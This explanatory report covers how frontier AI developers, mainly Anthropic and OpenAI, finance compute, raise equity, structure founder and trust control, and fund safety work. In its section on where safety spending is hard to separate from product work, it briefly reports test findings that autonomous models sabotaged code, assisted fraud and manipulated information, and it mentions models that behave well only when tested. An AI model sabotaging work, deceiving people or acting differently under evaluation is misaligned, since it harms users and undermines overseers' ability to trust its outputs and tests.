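# How AI developers finance their work and set money aside for safety

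## What AI developers spend money on, and which part of it bears on safety

A frontier AI developer is a company whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable that exist. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies pay for computing power, staff and data long before customers pay for the resulting models, so they depend on money from shareholders, lenders, suppliers or a parent company. Some of that money bears on safety because it pays for research into how models fail and for the safeguards around them, allows a company to pause work without going bankrupt, compensates people who are harmed, or serves purposes outside the business. Company accounts do not normally list this money separately, so anyone looking for it has to start from the ordinary costs.

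### What the money buys

The largest cost is compute, the industry's word for specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Developers use compute for experiments that show which designs and methods work, and for training, which adjusts a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how the model behaves. After release, answering each customer request takes further computation, called inference. Developers also pay researchers and engineers, often partly in shares, and they pay for data. This includes text, code and images that they collect or license, and examples that specialists write and grade for them.

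Anthropic offers the clearest view of these costs because it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and first had to publish a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The table below shows Anthropic's operating expenses for the first half of 2026. The split of compute comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The total is the half-year's revenue plus the operating loss, both taken from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

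| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $ billion | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 5.93 | 35% |
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 14% |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | 0.64 | 4% |
| Everything else, including staff, data, marketing and fees to resellers | 8.03 | 47% |
| Total | 16.98 | 100% |

The split between training and free access is partly the outlet's own estimate. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it is divided, so these accounts don't show how much goes to safety research. The last row of costs also combines different expenses, including pay for a workforce of about 5,300, a headcount that thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes from the prospectus.

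Later figures show much the same proportions. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses, or 55%, on compute and infrastructure in the nine months to 30 September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion, or 58%, for the whole of 2025. Compute spending has accelerated, however. Subtracting the half-year figure from the nine-month figure leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, more than in the previous two quarters together. About half of that, $5.0 billion, was for capacity under short-term contracts, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity it orders years ahead.

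### How developers pay for it

Revenue is the simplest source, since a company owes nobody a return on it. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half it kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. It then spent more than the remainder on research, training, selling and other costs. But revenue can fall quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's sales and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

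A company that sells shares gets cash it doesn't have to repay. In return, the buyers own part of the company, with a claim on future profits and usually a vote. The largest example from a standalone developer is Anthropic's listing, in which the company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

A convertible note is a loan that the holder can turn into shares instead of taking repayment in cash. Young companies use such notes when they and their investors don't want to set a share price yet, or when an investor wants a lender's protection first. Suppose an investor lends $100 and may later take ten shares, worth $10 each at the time of the loan, instead of the money. If the share price rises to $50, the right to those shares is worth $500. The note is still a debt in the books, so a company that values it at market prices records the extra $400 as a loss, although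 no cash has left the business. Changes like this in the value of Anthropic's notes and similar instruments made up $94.3 billion of the $104.0 billion net loss it reported for the nine months, while the loss from running the company was $1.26 billion.

An ordinary loan is stricter because the borrower must pay interest and return the money on fixed dates whether or not business is good, and lenders have a claim on the company's assets ahead of shareholders. A credit line is a lender's promise to lend up to a limit on request. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September. Cash and short-term investments made up $131.9 billion of that, so roughly $15 billion was unused credit.

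Leasing equipment or buildings for several years is economically close to borrowing the purchase price, because the payments are fixed and the tenant usually cannot leave early. Anthropic's five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, for processors that Google designed, commit it to about $161.2 billion in rent before interest, and only a default would end them. Its debt in the narrow sense was $6.2 billion, all in convertible notes issued to Amazon, so the debt figure alone leaves out most of what the company has promised to pay.

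Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams can also draw on a parent company's cash. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta earn large profits from advertising and can use them to pay for model development. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. A parent can fund a developer through years of losses, but it can also withdraw the money by an internal decision. Outsiders also see less of the developer's finances, because the group's accounts largely combine the cost of models with other costs.

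A purchase commitment is a contract to buy future computing capacity. It brings in no cash, but it shifts the job of raising cash to the supplier, who can borrow against the signed contract to build a data centre. Anthropic's commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in its filing of 10 November 2026, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the contracts bind much more tightly than others. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 regardless of how much capacity it uses. Its contract with SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027.

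### When safety costs arise, and who may decide to bear them

Some safety costs, such as researchers' pay, are steady, while others depend on what a new model can do. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Common examples are the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, to carry out serious cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research itself. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer tightens security around the weights, adds filters that block dangerous requests, or limits who may use the model. Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks.

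Reaching a threshold can bring a large cost or delay sales, and developers can't know the date when they set their budgets. Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus of 2 November, quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" one such threshold, its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Developers write these rules and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has met them, which limits how much investors and the public can rely on them.

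Company law partly determines whether directors may accept such costs. Directors of an ordinary American company are under strong legal and commercial pressure to put shareholders' financial interests first. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance those interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's board must weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found in copies from the State of Delaware that the company's first certificate, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". OpenAI's main operating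 company is also a public benefit corporation.

The public benefit corporation form lets directors spend on safety at the expense of profit, but it does not require them to spend any particular sum or set any money aside. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit, so the people the company's purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue unless they own enough shares. Anthropic has tried to strengthen the arrangement with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board.

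### Safety-relevant capital

This report uses its own term, "safety-relevant capital", for money or assets that pay for safety work, let a developer afford a pause, cover harm to others, or are reserved for public purposes. Accountants, regulators and rating agencies have no such category, and no developer publishes a total for it.

The most familiar use of money for safety is to pay for research into why models deceive or disobey, tests for dangerous abilities, and controls on access. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model and restricted one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass a verification programme for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Checking applicants takes staff and systems, and the company loses a sale whenever it turns an applicant away.

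Money can also keep a developer solvent through a pause, a period in which it stops training or selling a model because of a danger. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. During such a delay, the company still pays wages, rent and the minimum charges on its compute contracts, while revenue from the new model comes later or not at all.

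Some spending compensates people outside the company for losses. In August 2026 Anthropic paid $450 million under its settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated copies of books, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which relies on a court status report. That harm came from how the company gathered data. A cyberattack or an accident involving a model could injure far more people, and there would be no settlement in place to establish who pays.

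Wider public purposes include research, grants and gifts that mainly benefit people outside the business. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies. Anthropic also recorded a charge of $2.1 billion over the nine months for matching employees' charitable donations. This was about 6% of operating expenses, though most of it was non-cash. It is unclear how much of either sum goes to AI safety, but spending does not have to go to safety to count in this category.

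### Where the boundary is hard to draw

Much of a developer's spending does one of these four jobs and also serves a commercial purpose. It makes sense to count this money as safety spending, because a safeguard works equally well whatever the motive behind it. But a company may drop the spending once it stops paying for itself, so it also makes sense to consider whether the company would still spend the money if the commercial reason disappeared.

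Both reasons are strong in the case of security. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or its limits on users, which endangers the public. The theft also endangers the company, because the thief gets a product that cost billions of dollars to make. Spending to protect the weights and the systems that run them therefore counts as safety-relevant, unlike spending to protect customer lists and product plans. A company would pay to defend the weights and these systems against rivals for commercial reasons, but those reasons are a less reliable guide to how much it will spend against a hostile state that wants the model for attacks rather than to sell. The extra spending on that stronger defence depends most on a commitment to safety. The training delay in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of such a commitment than a security budget would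 be, since the company gave up time in a fast-moving market, although here too it was guarding a valuable asset.

Alignment research, which aims to make models act as their developers and users intend, is harder to separate from product development. Business Standard reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information. A business that uses Claude to write software wants a model that does not sabotage code, and it will pay more for one. Research to prevent such sabotage belongs in safety-relevant capital, and its overlap with product development is welcome because it gives Anthropic a reason to continue the research in a bad year. The commercial incentive is weaker for fixing faults that customers would not notice, such as a model behaving well only during tests, and for work that makes a product less useful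 to some buyers, such as blocking certain biological questions.

thezvi reads the prospectus sceptically on this point and argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. Some allowance is due for the audience, since companies write prospectuses for investors and with lawyers at hand. Even so, a developer that presents safety to its shareholders chiefly as good business will find it harder to defend the spending when the two diverge.

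General cash reserves raise a different difficulty, because they are not set aside for a particular purpose. Anthropic's $131.9 billion at the end of September would help it through a pause, but the money also earns interest, reassures suppliers and pays for new data centres, and the board can commit it to any of these uses without breaking a promise. Subtracting the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following year leaves about $61 billion, before wages and other costs and before any new revenue or proceeds from the listing. A developer can afford a pause only if it has more cash than the payments due during the pause, and any calculation of that surplus holds only for the day it is made. Between Anthropic's filings of 2 and 10 November 2026, its total commitments rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, and the part due within the year rose from $69.8 billion to $70.7 billion.

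## Money from investors, and the say it buys

Investors supplied most of the cash that would carry Anthropic through a pause. The company raised $141.1 billion between its founding in 2021 and the end of June 2026, and Zvi notes from the prospectus that it had spent very little of this. Because the company never has to repay shareholders, their money suits uncertain safety work better than a loan does. But shareholders with enough votes can replace the directors who set the safety budget.

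Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to outsiders but keep most of the control from them. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI get money from larger corporate groups in which one or two founders hold the decisive votes.

### How the main developers raise equity

A private company raises equity in rounds. In each round, it agrees on a share price with a small group of investors, and that price implies a valuation for the whole company. In a listing, or initial public offering, the company sells shares to the public, who can then trade them on an exchange. A developer that is part of a profitable group doesn't need to raise money in either of these ways.

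The table below gives figures as of December 2026. The OpenAI amounts come from Your AI Reference (2026), a news summary site, and the Anthropic amounts from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The size of SpaceX's listing comes from Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), and its valuation from BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO*.

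| Developer | Where its equity comes from | Largest recent sale of shares | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private rounds; listing postponed to 2027 | $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Private rounds, then a listing | $81.3 billion listing and $26 billion private placement in November 2026, at about $1.5 trillion | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes normally decide the other three |
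| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | SpaceX's listing in June 2026, about $75 billion at $1.77 trillion | Elon Musk, through his control of SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Cash flow of its parent, Alphabet | None for the AI business | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of the votes |
| Meta | Its own cash flow | None for the AI business | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes |

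OpenAI will depend on private rounds for longer than it planned. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put the total it had raised by December 2025 at $58 billion, from backers that included Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese technology group SoftBank. The March 2026 round alone raised more than twice that amount. OpenAI had planned to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it delayed the listing to address safety concerns, according to BusinessToday. Outsiders cannot tell how much those concerns influenced the decision. Chip and cloud shares had also come under pressure by November, which would give any seller a reason to wait for a better market. The delay affects control because a large private investor can negotiate special terms, which a buyer on the stock exchange cannot do.

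Anthropic's valuation rose quickly, which gave the company much more bargaining power with investors. It went from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that September and $350 billion in November, after deals with Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). In May 2026 a group of investment firms that included Sequoia and Capital Group led a $65 billion round at $965 billion. An investment of $10 billion would have bought about 16% of the company at the March 2025 valuation but about 0.7% at the listing price, too small a stake in a popular offering for the buyer to insist on a board seat.

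The listing consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic sold 956 million of them, for about $79.4 billion before fees, and existing holders sold the rest. The underwriters, the banks that organised the sale, had an option on another 147 million, for a total of 1.127 billion shares. According to Observer, Anthropic said it would use its proceeds for operating expenses, computing and infrastructure, hiring and keeping staff, taxes on employees' share awards, possible acquisitions and general corporate purposes. Several of these categories can include safety research, but the list doesn't include an amount for it.

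Suppliers bought the private placement, a sale to chosen buyers held alongside the listing at the same price. Google and Nvidia each agreed to put in $10 billion, the chip designer AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Google and AMD were partly fulfilling earlier promises. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Amazon, the other large supplier among the shareholders, has committed up to $33 billion over the years, some of it payable only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones.

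A supplier that owns shares in an AI developer makes money from its stake and from selling the developer chips or cloud services. If Anthropic stopped training for six months because of a danger, an ordinary investor might lose on the share price, but a chip supplier could also lose orders. Suppliers therefore have more reason than most shareholders to dislike a pause, which makes the terms of their shares important.

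xAI's position is simpler. Someone who wants to invest in it has to buy SpaceX, with its rockets and satellites, and cannot separately price or vote on how the AI business handles risk. The same is true of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams. At all three groups the founders' votes outweigh those of any outside investor, but none of them has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit that chooses directors for the sake of a public mission.

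### What each class of Anthropic share carries

Anthropic's founders got their extra votes only shortly before the listing. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing the votes to help shield the founders from outside shareholders, and that its leaders had never had them before. A month later, the company was asking existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Earlier investors therefore had a say in giving up their influence, while new investors in the listing could only accept the arrangement or not buy shares.

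Class A shares are the ordinary shares that trade on Nasdaq, and each carries one vote and a claim on future profits. However many exist, their holders together never have more than 49.9% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic warns in its filing that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Lichtenberg (2026) describes the five share classes and quotes this warning in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

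Class N shares give their holders an equal claim on profits, but the holders can vote only in the few cases where the law requires it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as mainly strategic business partners. The buyers in the private placement received Class N shares, and the company's own Public Benefit Fund holds some too. When a holder sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and gain a vote. Google, for example, can profit from Anthropic's growth and sell its stake, but it cannot use that stake to vote for faster releases or against a pause.

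A single Class F share gives the founders their majority. It belongs to Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own together: the chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. The share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Its number of votes changes with the number of other voting shares to keep that percentage constant. If there are 7 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 8.03 billion. The company can therefore keep raising money from the public without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

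Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven normally decide, and Dario Amodei cannot control the company alone. The founders also vote their own Class A shares as they like. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holdings at about 1.6% of the total votes after the listing. Together with the Class F share, these holdings give the founders roughly 61% of the votes when they all agree. Their personal holdings, including options and share awards, come to about 1.67 billion shares, or around 9% of the company at its full valuation. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 2% of today's company, but they would keep the 50.1% of votes that comes with the Class F share.

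The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits, and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were occupied. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

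Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified matters but give them no claim on profits. According to Zvi, the company allocates these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. These votes matter mainly because they affect whether anyone can overrule the trust.

### Who prevails at Anthropic when they disagree

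The founders can outvote all other shareholders on matters put to a general shareholder vote. If every outside Class A holder supported a proposal to publish the safety budget, a majority of the founders could still defeat it. Public shareholders gain real influence only if the founders split. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would too.

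The trust has more power than the founders over who sits on the board. It elects four of the seven directors, and the Class F share carries no vote on those seats. The other three are the two Amodeis and a director the company had not yet named when it wrote the draft described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider unsafe. The trustees cannot order the company to hold it back, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The filing also does not let them dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They can advise the board to stop the release. If the board refuses, they can remove the Class T directors and elect others, and the new majority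 can instruct the chief executive or replace him. That might take too long if the release is days away, so in practice the trust has more influence over the kind of people who run the company than over a particular launch.

Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders can block one. A rival that wanted Anthropic's models without its restraint would have to win over both groups. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warns investors that the structure makes it harder to carry out an unwanted takeover or remove directors by a shareholder vote.

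Zvi concludes from the filing that the founders can also overrule the trust, but only if the employees join them. Anthropic had already announced when it set up the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. There are good reasons to allow an override, because trustees can make mistakes too. But employees are not independent, since they depend on the founders for their jobs and own shares that a long pause would make less valuable.

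Stock exchange rules do little to strengthen outside shareholders' position. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise have only independent members. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

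Founder control can end. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being at fault in certain ways. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so even united shareholders would need several years to replace all the directors they elect. The trust would keep its majority throughout, and fewer people would be able to resist it than today.

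### How investors changed OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares because nobody owns it. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit to raise money, with a limit on what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a kind of donation.

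On paper, OpenAI's structure gave investors almost no control. Microsoft became by far the largest investor without getting a board seat. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and almost the whole staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Microsoft had no vote, but it had enough leverage because it could offer the staff money and computing capacity if they left.

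Anthropic's trustees have the right to change the company's board, as OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss their chief executive, but such a right has little effect if the staff and main suppliers refuse to accept its use. Anthropic's structure is sturdier in one respect, because the trustees would act through directors they had chosen over several years rather than through a sudden vote of a small, divided board, though the structure has not yet been tested in a real dispute.

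Investors then began to press OpenAI to change its structure. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion, and news organisations reported that the investors could ask for their money back if it did not remove the limit on profits within two years. SoftBank had no control over OpenAI's board, but the following spring it also tied funding to a change in governance. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, and disclosed in its announcement of 1 April 2025 that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

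SoftBank and OpenAI's managers both wanted the change. In December 2024 the managers had published a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business, and SoftBank's condition made it expensive to abandon or delay the change. The main resistance came from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its offices. State attorneys general supervise charities, and they could have sued over the terms on which a charity gave up control of such a valuable business. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

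In the recapitalisation that followed on 28 October 2025, investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, with no limit on what they could earn. Microsoft received about 27%. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, also received a stake and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. SoftBank completed its investment before the end of the year.

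The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent. Kathy Jennings of Delaware published hers in a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California agreed to similar terms with OpenAI in a memorandum. When deciding questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend meetings of the company's board, but he may not be a director of the company.

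On safety questions, OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule than Anthropic's, who must weigh shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Public officials can also go to court to enforce OpenAI's rule, whereas the balance at Anthropic depends mainly on the directors themselves and on shareholders with enough stock to sue. OpenAI's weak point was that when the recapitalisation took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the supervisors were largely supervising themselves. The rule also covers only decisions that someone recognises as being about safety, and a choice to spend less on testing and more on a new product may reach the board as an ordinary budget question.

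SoftBank and the other investors thus got the profits they wanted but no right to elect directors. This was probably a good bargain for them, because the old cap would have sent the largest gains to the nonprofit, and the safety rules don't reduce shareholders' returns until someone uses them to stop a product.

### Whether insulated founders protect safety spending

The case for insulating founders is that when a developer delays a model for safety or keeps researchers on safety work that brings in no sales, its shareholders bear the cost at once, while most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares. Suppose Anthropic held back a model for two quarters and its share price fell by a third. At a company with ordinary voting, a hedge fund could buy a stake cheaply, promise other shareholders a quick recovery and campaign for directors who would release the model and cut the research.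 At Anthropic the campaign would be pointless because the fund could not win the vote. Popular AI makes a similar argument for protecting long-term research from demands for faster returns.

Anthropic has made the kind of choices that such a fund would attack. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually strong in cybersecurity. According to The Straits Times, it also told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so it could direct its computing power to research and safety priorities. But it made both choices before the founders had their extra votes, so they show that the founders were willing to forgo revenue, but not that they needed 50.1% of the votes to do so. A counterargument is that Anthropic was then a private company that could choose its investors, and it had raised money from people who knew its views. Since November 2026, anyone has been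 able to buy the shares, including people who want a different policy.

Investors' returns do not seem to suffer much when they give up votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who looked at technology listings from 1980 onwards and compared each company's returns in the three years after it listed with those of similar stocks. Companies with several classes of shares came out roughly 19 percentage points ahead, and companies with only one class fell 2.4 points behind. The difference may have little to do with voting rights, since the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can demand special shares. Share prices also do not measure harm to the public. Still, the figures help to explain why investors bought Anthropic's shares. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, had treated founder control and the trust's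 future as open questions. It scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 after the filing, which left more room for it to fall than to rise.

Critics of founder control answer that it protects bad decisions as much as good ones. Meta, for example, resisted for years when shareholders tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes meant that they could not win. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The shareholders had raised a real risk, both to children and to the company's value, but could not make the board act on it. A board at a company with ordinary voting might also have ignored them, but it would have had to persuade the other shareholders first.

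Shareholders have tried the same method on AI, with little success. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital submitted proposals at the annual meetings of Alphabet and Meta, asking each company to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Both boards opposed them, and both proposals failed. They concerned current uses of AI products, not the catastrophic risks that capability thresholds address. No comparable proposal is publicly known at Anthropic, which has had outside shareholders of this kind only since 19 November 2026. No investor in Anthropic or OpenAI is publicly known to have made its funding conditional on a safety budget or testing standard. SoftBank's demand about profits is still the best-documented case of an investor seeking a change in a developer's governance.

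Such demands are rare, which weakens both arguments a little. If shareholders rarely ask for more safety, the public loses less when they have no votes. The founders have also needed less protection so far than they claim, if shareholders have not publicly asked for less safety. They may need more if Anthropic reports a few quarters of disappointing results.

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that Meta has no body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and appointed four of its seven directors. Meta's controlling founder faces no other body with power over the board. This is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic's founders escape accountability, but its strength depends on the trustees. Anthropic describes them as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Zvi thinks the trust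 looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of the four trustees support his view. Experienced outsiders may well notice that a chief executive is misleading them, but they are less certain to notice a flaw in a technical argument that a model is safe, unless they have staff or advisers who can check it.

The founders' wealth gives them a personal motive for growth. After selling some of their holdings in the offering, each still held shares, options and awards worth nearly $20 billion at the listing price. The pledge to give away 80% reduces what they personally stand to gain, but they still have an interest in a high share price because it would mean more money for the charities. They could reasonably see the good those gifts would do as a reason to keep growing.

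Voting control also doesn't protect the founders from competition. Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own development. If that reading is right, shareholders are not the main obstacle to a long pause, and the founders could hold every vote and still feel unable to stop. The founders can ignore a shareholder who wants faster growth, but no shareholder vote can cancel what Anthropic owes its suppliers and lenders, including the rent on its chips.

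## Borrowed money: chip leases, guarantees and credit ratings

Some of that rent goes to special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that their backers create only to own the chips and borrow against them. In 2026 banks and investment firms agreed to put about $98 billion into two vehicles that buy chips for Anthropic, while Anthropic's own balance sheet showed $6.2 billion of debt. The vehicles let a young company use far more equipment than it could buy on its own credit. They also determine who loses money if the company cannot pay, and so who has a financial reason to care how safely it operates.

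### How a chip lease works

The developer signs a lease that commits it to a fixed rent for several years. The vehicle's backers show the lease to banks and funds, which lend to the vehicle against the promised rent. The vehicle uses the loan to buy chips from the supplier, which delivers them to a data centre. The developer runs its models on the chips and pays rent to the vehicle, which uses most of the money to pay interest and repay the loan.

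Suppose a vehicle borrows $100 million at 6% and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. It needs about $23.7 million a year in rent to make these payments, and after two years it still owes $63.5 million. If the developer goes bankrupt at that point and no other company wants to rent the chips, the vehicle has to sell them. A sale at $40 million would leave the lenders $23.5 million short. Used chips can lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and nobody can confidently predict what today's chips will sell for in three years.

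Lenders have several ways to limit this risk. The vehicle owns the chips, so the developer's other creditors normally cannot seize them. Lenders can also split the debt by rank. Senior lenders, who hold the "first lien" on the chips, are repaid before junior lenders, who hold the "second lien" and charge more for the risk. A stronger company can also give a credit guarantee, a promise to pay some of the debt if the borrower does not. In Anthropic's case, the guarantor is Broadcom, which sells the chips.

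### Big Sky and North Star

The first of Anthropic's two deals, Big Sky, closed in June 2026. Broadcom (2026) announced it with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as the start of a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for several developers, including OpenAI. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. An Apollo business formed the vehicle and raised the money in three tranches, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*, which draws on the Financial Times.

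The second deal, North Star, followed on 26 October, the day Anthropic made its prospectus public. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced that they would finance a new vehicle, with the first deliveries in 2027. They did not say how much of the debt was senior, but two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that about $43.5 billion was, according to CNA's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The figures for North Star's junior debt come from CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*.

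| | Big Sky, June 2026 | North Star, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Computing capacity | More than 1 gigawatt | 1.5 gigawatts |
| Senior debt | About $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Most that Broadcom may have to pay | $29 billion | About $43 billion |
| Junior debt | About $4.5 billion | $18 billion |
| Interest on senior debt | 5.75% on $24 billion; one percentage point above US Treasuries on $6 billion | Not published |
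| Interest on junior debt | 8.5% | Over 10% on the $9 billion from Blackstone's funds |

In Big Sky, Broadcom promised to cover the interest on the senior debt if Anthropic's payments fell short. In North Star, if Anthropic stops paying and the vehicle sells the chips, Broadcom makes up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report.

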